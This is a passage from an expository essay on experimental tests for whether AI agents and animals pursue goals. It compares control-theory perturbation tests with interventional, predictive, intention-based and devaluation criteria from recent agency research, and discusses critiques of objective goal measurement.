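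Marken recommends disturbing one candidate at a time in this way, but says this isn't always possible. For example, almost any change to a ball's optical acceleration also changes its optical velocity. In the experiment on distance and angle, he had to compare simulated controllers with the human data instead. He suggests virtual reality for the fly-ball problem, since a computer can calculate a path that disturbs only one candidate. A simulator makes the same thing possible with a trained agent, although a network may handle physically impossible movements less well than the Brown players did.

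When there are too many candidate variables to tell apart by hand, the experimenter can build a simple controller for each one, simulate a range of disturbances, and use those for which the predictions differ most. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes a similar approach for studying people, based on how engineers identify unknown systems. In this approach, the choice of disturbances determines how much the experimenter can learn from the data, and a model succeeds only if it reproduces behavior under disturbances that weren't used to build it. For example, a controller that holds optical acceleration at zero would match behavior with ordinary fly balls but fail to match it when gravity changed.

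### Testing many candidates

A long list also produces false positives. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 latents, one of which measures the controlled variable, and each wrong latent has a 5 percent chance of passing. About 50 wrong latents will pass, as well as the right one. Retesting the survivors on fresh runs should leave two or three wrong ones, and a third round will probably remove those. The experimenter could instead run a single round with a much stricter threshold. If each wrong latent has a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing, for example, the chance of any false positive stays below 5 percent.

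Neither method removes a wrong candidate if the machine really does reduce its variance. The temperature of the first room, for example, will have a factor of 2 in every round, however many runs the experimenter adds. Removing such candidates requires a different disturbance, so each new round should use new kinds of disturbance as well as new runs.

As in the eigenvalue search, the winning variable's score is likely to be too high, so the experimenter should recalculate it on new runs.

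### How far behavior can identify a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behavior. It is more ambitious than the test, and some of its limits are mathematical. A reward of zero in every situation is compatible with any behavior, because every action is then equally good. Less trivially, many different reward functions have exactly the same best policy.

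To see why, attach any number Φ to each situation, such as minus the robot's distance from the bay. Let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the agent values each later step less than the one before. Now add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation) to the reward at every step. With discounting, the additions over a whole run are

**(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + (γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂) + …**

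Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. As long as Φ stays within bounds, only −Φ₀ remains, and the robot can't change Φ₀ because it depends only on the starting situation. The best policy is therefore the same whether the robot is rewarded only for deliveries or also gains reward for approaching the bay and loses it for retreating. This holds for any layout and any disturbance, so no experiment on a perfectly trained robot could show which of the two rewards it had.

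Other rewards are indistinguishable only in some environments. On ordinary fly balls, a catcher rewarded for keeping optical acceleration at zero could run much like Belousov and colleagues' catcher, whose cost depended on the final distance from the ball. A ball fast enough to make their catcher turn away would reveal the difference. Testing in varied environments therefore narrows the possible rewards, but it can't distinguish rewards that differ only by terms that cancel.

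Inferring a reward also requires an assumption about the agent's competence. A robot that heads for the bay may want to be there and choose its actions well, or it may want to be as far away as possible and always choose the worst action for that purpose. Both descriptions predict the same movements in every environment. Most people would reject the second as absurd, but the choice is less obvious when an agent is only partly skilled. If the robot stops 2 meters short of the bay, it may want to stop there, or it may want to reach the bay and be bad at parking. The test can show that the robot returns to the 2-meter mark whenever something pushes it toward or away from the bay. Finding out whether it would go closer if it could requires a further experiment, such as giving it an easier approach to the bay.

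## The test compared with interventional definitions of agency

Suppose the test shows that the warehouse robot controls its distance from the bay. Whether this makes the robot an agent, and the bay its goal, depends on the definitions of "agent" and "goal". Researchers have proposed several that are precise enough to check, and under some of them a system can pass the test without being an agent.

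### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A plumber who plugs a pipe fits this definition, because the plumber would have picked a bigger plug if the pipe had been wider. A rock that happens to block the pipe just as well does not, because it would have been the same size however wide the pipe was.

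Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

**0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70**

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went where it chose only a quarter of the time, the two chances would swap, and a mouse that knew this would choose left.

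Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable to describe such changes. Object-level variables record which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese in a single run. Each has a mechanism variable that describes the rule behind it. These are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. Putting the mouse on the left-hand square once is an object-level intervention. Changing how slippery the ice is in every run is a mechanism intervention, and the mouse can learn about it from earlier runs. The experimenter measures the decision rule after the mouse has finished learning.

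Their discovery algorithm first finds out which variables respond to which. The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one and checks whether the other changes. Here the decision rule responds both to the ice and to the placing of the cheese. Two more checks show why it responds:

- **Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position.** The mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Nothing in the model depends on the cheese in turn, so the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.
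- **Make the mouse's position independent of its choice.** The mouse stops responding to the placing of the cheese, so it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

The algorithm therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility. A system without decisions contains no agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the true diagram, but only under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The algorithm could miss a clumsy agent because the agent failed to adapt.

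### Goals that predict behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict its behavior.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The experimenter supposes that the mouse wants cheese and works out the most random behavior possible at each level of success. The closest match is a model that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for a coin flip:

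**(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19**

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since it is unlikely to do that by chance.

An experimenter who doesn't know the goal can search for the utility function with the highest score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area of a grid from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but its score for the best utility function they could find stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal narrower than the true reward predicted its behavior better.

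The score describes what a system does in ordinary conditions. If every delivery starts from the same place and nothing random happens, a machine that plays back the warehouse robot's movements scores as high as the robot. The bay and the lamp also get equal scores while the lamp hangs over the bay. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not carry over to new conditions and suggest computing it under interventions. If something displaced the robot during the runs, the playback machine's score would fall, and the measure would be much closer to the test.

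### Outcomes that an agent intends

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

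This is almost the reverse of the test, because the experimenter secures the outcome, instead of disturbing it, and checks whether the effort stops. Powers similarly predicted that rats would stop pressing the lever once free food supplied as much as they were working for.

The definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which is hard to observe in a network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral version, based only on whether the agent's policy changes when the experimenter fixes the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when the change benefits it.

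They apply the behavioral version to the CoinRun agents. The agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level kept running there even with a coin directly in front of it, so they conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places took the coin instead of continuing to the end. But putting a coin in front of an agent only makes the coin easy to get, and doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. To guarantee that, the experimenter would have to give the agent the coin whatever it did, and the agent might have no way of knowing that this would happen.

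A prompt can tell a language model that an outcome is already guaranteed. When a user described a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, advised calling for emergency help and not treating it at home. When the message added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

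The same method gave a doubtful result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence made the danger obvious by naming the explosive. The experimenter could check this with a message that names the explosive but doesn't claim to know how to make it. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) takes a similar precaution by requiring the model's action to change in the right direction when a decisive fact changes, and to stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes.

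### Outcomes that lose their value

A rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food or pressing out of habit. Researchers use outcome devaluation to tell which. They train the rat, then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection that causes illness. Then they let the rat press the lever again without delivering food, so that it can't learn from new results. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that moderately trained rats press less after the food is devalued, as if they were pursuing it, but extensively trained rats often keep pressing.

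*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes a second criterion alongside devaluation, which is whether the animal responds to a change in the contingency, the link between action and outcome. For example, the experimenter might start delivering food whether or not the rat presses.

A habit can still be good feedback control, as when an experienced driver corrects for gusts of wind without thinking about the destination. The test can show that the driver keeps the car in its lane, while devaluation would show whether the driver still takes the usual road to work on a day off.

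*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two ways to devalue an outcome for a language-model agent that has learned from consequences. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The paper also warns that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behavior alone reveals little about how it solves them.

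One of the grid-world experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* resembles a contingency change. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key in every run. In grids without a door, where the key was useless, it still collected the key in 17 percent of runs. Some of these pickups may have been accidental, because the model collected the key whenever it crossed the key's square. But 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, which would be something like a habit.

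The criteria differ in what the experimenter changes and when the system has a chance to adapt:

| Criterion | What the experimenter changes | When the system can adapt | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the controlled variable | The variable itself | During the run | Which variable the system controls, and how tightly |
| Adapting policy | How actions affect the world, or which results count | Between runs, by learning or retraining | Whether there is an agent, and what its decisions and utilities are |
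| Predictive score | Nothing | No adaptation needed | How well a suspected goal predicts behavior |
| Guaranteed outcome | Whether the outcome depends on the action | Once it can detect the guarantee | Which outcomes the agent intends |
| Devaluation | What the outcome is worth | Between training and testing | Whether the action is goal-directed or habitual |
| Contingency change | Whether the action produces the outcome | During further experience | Whether the action depends on its effect |

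### Five systems compared

We can apply these criteria to the same five systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and the frozen policy, while the other verdicts follow from the definitions, not from experiments. The column on certain outcomes assumes that the outcome hasn't happened yet but is sure to.

| System | Controls a variable? | Changes its policy? | Predictable from a goal? | Stops if the outcome is certain? | Stops if the outcome loses its value? |
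|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed lookup table | Possibly | No | Possibly | Only if the table covers this | Only if the table covers this |
| Frozen network without memory | Possibly | No | Possibly | Only if it learned to in training | Only if it learned to in training |
| Language-model agent | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

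The ball fails the test because the shape of the bowl accounts for its return. But a ball released from rest always rolls toward the bottom, so the goal of being near the bottom predicts its direction every time. If we treat that direction as a decision, the ball scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. This is consistent with Dennett's view, since describing the ball as having a goal is useful for prediction. A high score therefore isn't evidence of feedback control.

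The thermostat passes the test. But if a second heater is due to come on in ten minutes, the thermostat keeps heating, because it senses only the present temperature. Once the second heater has warmed the room, the thermostat switches off because its reading has changed, but its policy is the same. It also heats an empty house until someone changes the setting.

The same distinction is a problem for the CoinRun example. A frozen agent that turns aside for a coin is also following the same policy with a different observation. Ward and colleagues seem to count this change of behavior as a change of policy, and on that reading a thermostat intends to warm the room. They concede that their behavioral definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

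A lookup table lists an action for every observation. If it contains the right corrections, it can control a variable as well as a network can, and no behavioral criterion can distinguish it from a network whose outputs always match the table's. In practice, tables and networks differ in how they handle unfamiliar situations. A table covering every black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), a system relying on a smaller table can only interpolate naively when given new data or a new kind of goal. A trained network may generalize much better, as the maze network did in new mazes.

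### Why the frozen network can pass one test and fail another

The verdicts on a frozen network differ because the two procedures change different parts of the loop. In the test, the experimenter changes the disturbance and checks whether the steering cancels it. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the experimenter changes something like *k*, the distance that one unit of steering moves the robot, and checks whether the policy, represented here by its gain *G*, adapts. Suppose a wiring fault reverses the steering, so that *k* changes from 2 to −2. If the policy is frozen at *G* = 10, the loop gain changes from 20 to −20, and each correction pushes the robot farther from its lane. A person would soon learn to steer the other way, but the frozen policy does not change. The robot can therefore pass the test and still not be an agent under this definition.

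Smaller changes can be misleading, because a frozen policy also steers less after engineers fit wheels that turn the robot more sharply. An experimenter applying the definition therefore has to compare the policies and not just the actions, for example by replaying recorded observations.

Kenton and colleagues reach a different conclusion when they include the process that made the system. If the steering had been reversed during training, training would have produced a policy that steered the other way, so the training process and its policy together count as an agent. Similarly, a thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because the designers would have designed it differently if the heater cooled the room.

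The two procedures can also identify different variables. If the developers started rewarding deliveries to another bay, retraining would produce a policy that went there, so the reward for deliveries is a utility of the training process. But the frozen policy may control its distance from the lamp. Goal misgeneralization is this kind of mismatch, and an experimenter who studied only the training process would miss it.

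MacDermott and colleagues object that it isn't clear which variables should count as mechanisms. Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and always goes there. If the cheese's location is treated as a mechanism, the mouse's rule changes from "go left" to "go right" when the cheese moves, and the algorithm identifies the mouse as an agent. If the location is treated as an ordinary observation, the mouse always follows the rule "go to the cheese", and the algorithm finds no agent. The algorithm could likewise classify the maze network either way, depending on which variables count as mechanisms. A list of the changes to which a frozen network responds correctly would be more informative. It might include moving the cheese but not reversing the controls.

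A language-model agent may have a longer list, because it can learn from its context while its parameters stay fixed. In the website experiments by Bai and colleagues, the models' scores fell much less when clicks failed at random than when a button silently required a double click. The models apparently coped better with setbacks than with a new rule, although interpreting the second result requires a baseline from agents that made no adjustment.

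Adapting to many such changes requires more than feedback control. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its world. A thermostat can hold a room's temperature steady without such a model.

### Does the observer decide what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument has roughly five premises:

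1. To measure goal-directedness, an observer has to specify the goal, and the same behavior fits many specifications. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger.
2. The result depends on how the observer models the situation. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement looks the same as pursuing the black hole.
3. Real agents influence one another, and models that allow for this either become too large to compute or restrict the intentions an agent can have.
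4. Looking inside a system doesn't settle the matter, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and a goal may depend partly on things outside the system.
5. If usefulness for prediction justifies attributing a goal, several attributions may be equally justified.

They conclude that a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself.

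The second premise only slightly weakens the test. If nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, its behavior isn't evidence of a goal, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, but that seems right when there is no evidence to find. The test likewise excludes any variable the system can't affect.

The third premise is mainly a problem for methods that calculate the best strategy. If two mice share a maze, an experimenter can move one and measure its recovery without solving a game. The other mouse may react in a way that helps or hinders the recovery, so the experimenter has to decide whether to let that mouse react or replay its recorded moves.

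To support the fourth premise, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers given only the networks' weights failed to identify which task each network had learned. This is evidence against reading goals directly from weights with such classifiers, but running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have easily shown which task each had learned. The test can identify a controlled variable without information about how the network implements the control.

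The fifth premise applies most directly to the predictive score. The test compares how far a variable moved with how far it would have moved without the system's response, so it doesn't depend on whether a description is useful.

The first premise does affect the test, since the experimenter chooses the candidate variables and decides where the system ends. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence in their method. In their example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeler leaves out the readings.

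The best reply is that the observer chooses what to test but doesn't determine the result. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that the observer decides how to divide the agent from its environment, but that randomized interventions give the measured differences a causal meaning. Two experimenters who use the same variable, disturbances and baseline should get the same stability factor, apart from chance, whatever they believe about the robot. Someone who thinks the robot is trying to wear a track in the floor can fill in the track and see whether the robot makes extra trips to restore it.

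An experimenter could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse in the same way, such as whether it would run after a replacement piece of cheese, or which part it would choose if someone separated the cheese from its proteins. Some descriptions will still predict the same response to every possible disturbance, and the choice between those is up to the observer. But nobody can try every disturbance, so two candidates that seem equivalent in the laboratory may still differ elsewhere, as the bay and the lamp would if someone moved the lamp. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

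One of their examples is harder to settle by experiment. A mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If it ignores blue cheese and runs to yellow soap, the test will show that it controls its distance from yellow things. Whether the mouse is "really" looking for cheese depends on whether we count the learning that made it seek yellow as part of the system, just as the conclusion about a frozen policy depends on whether we include its training.
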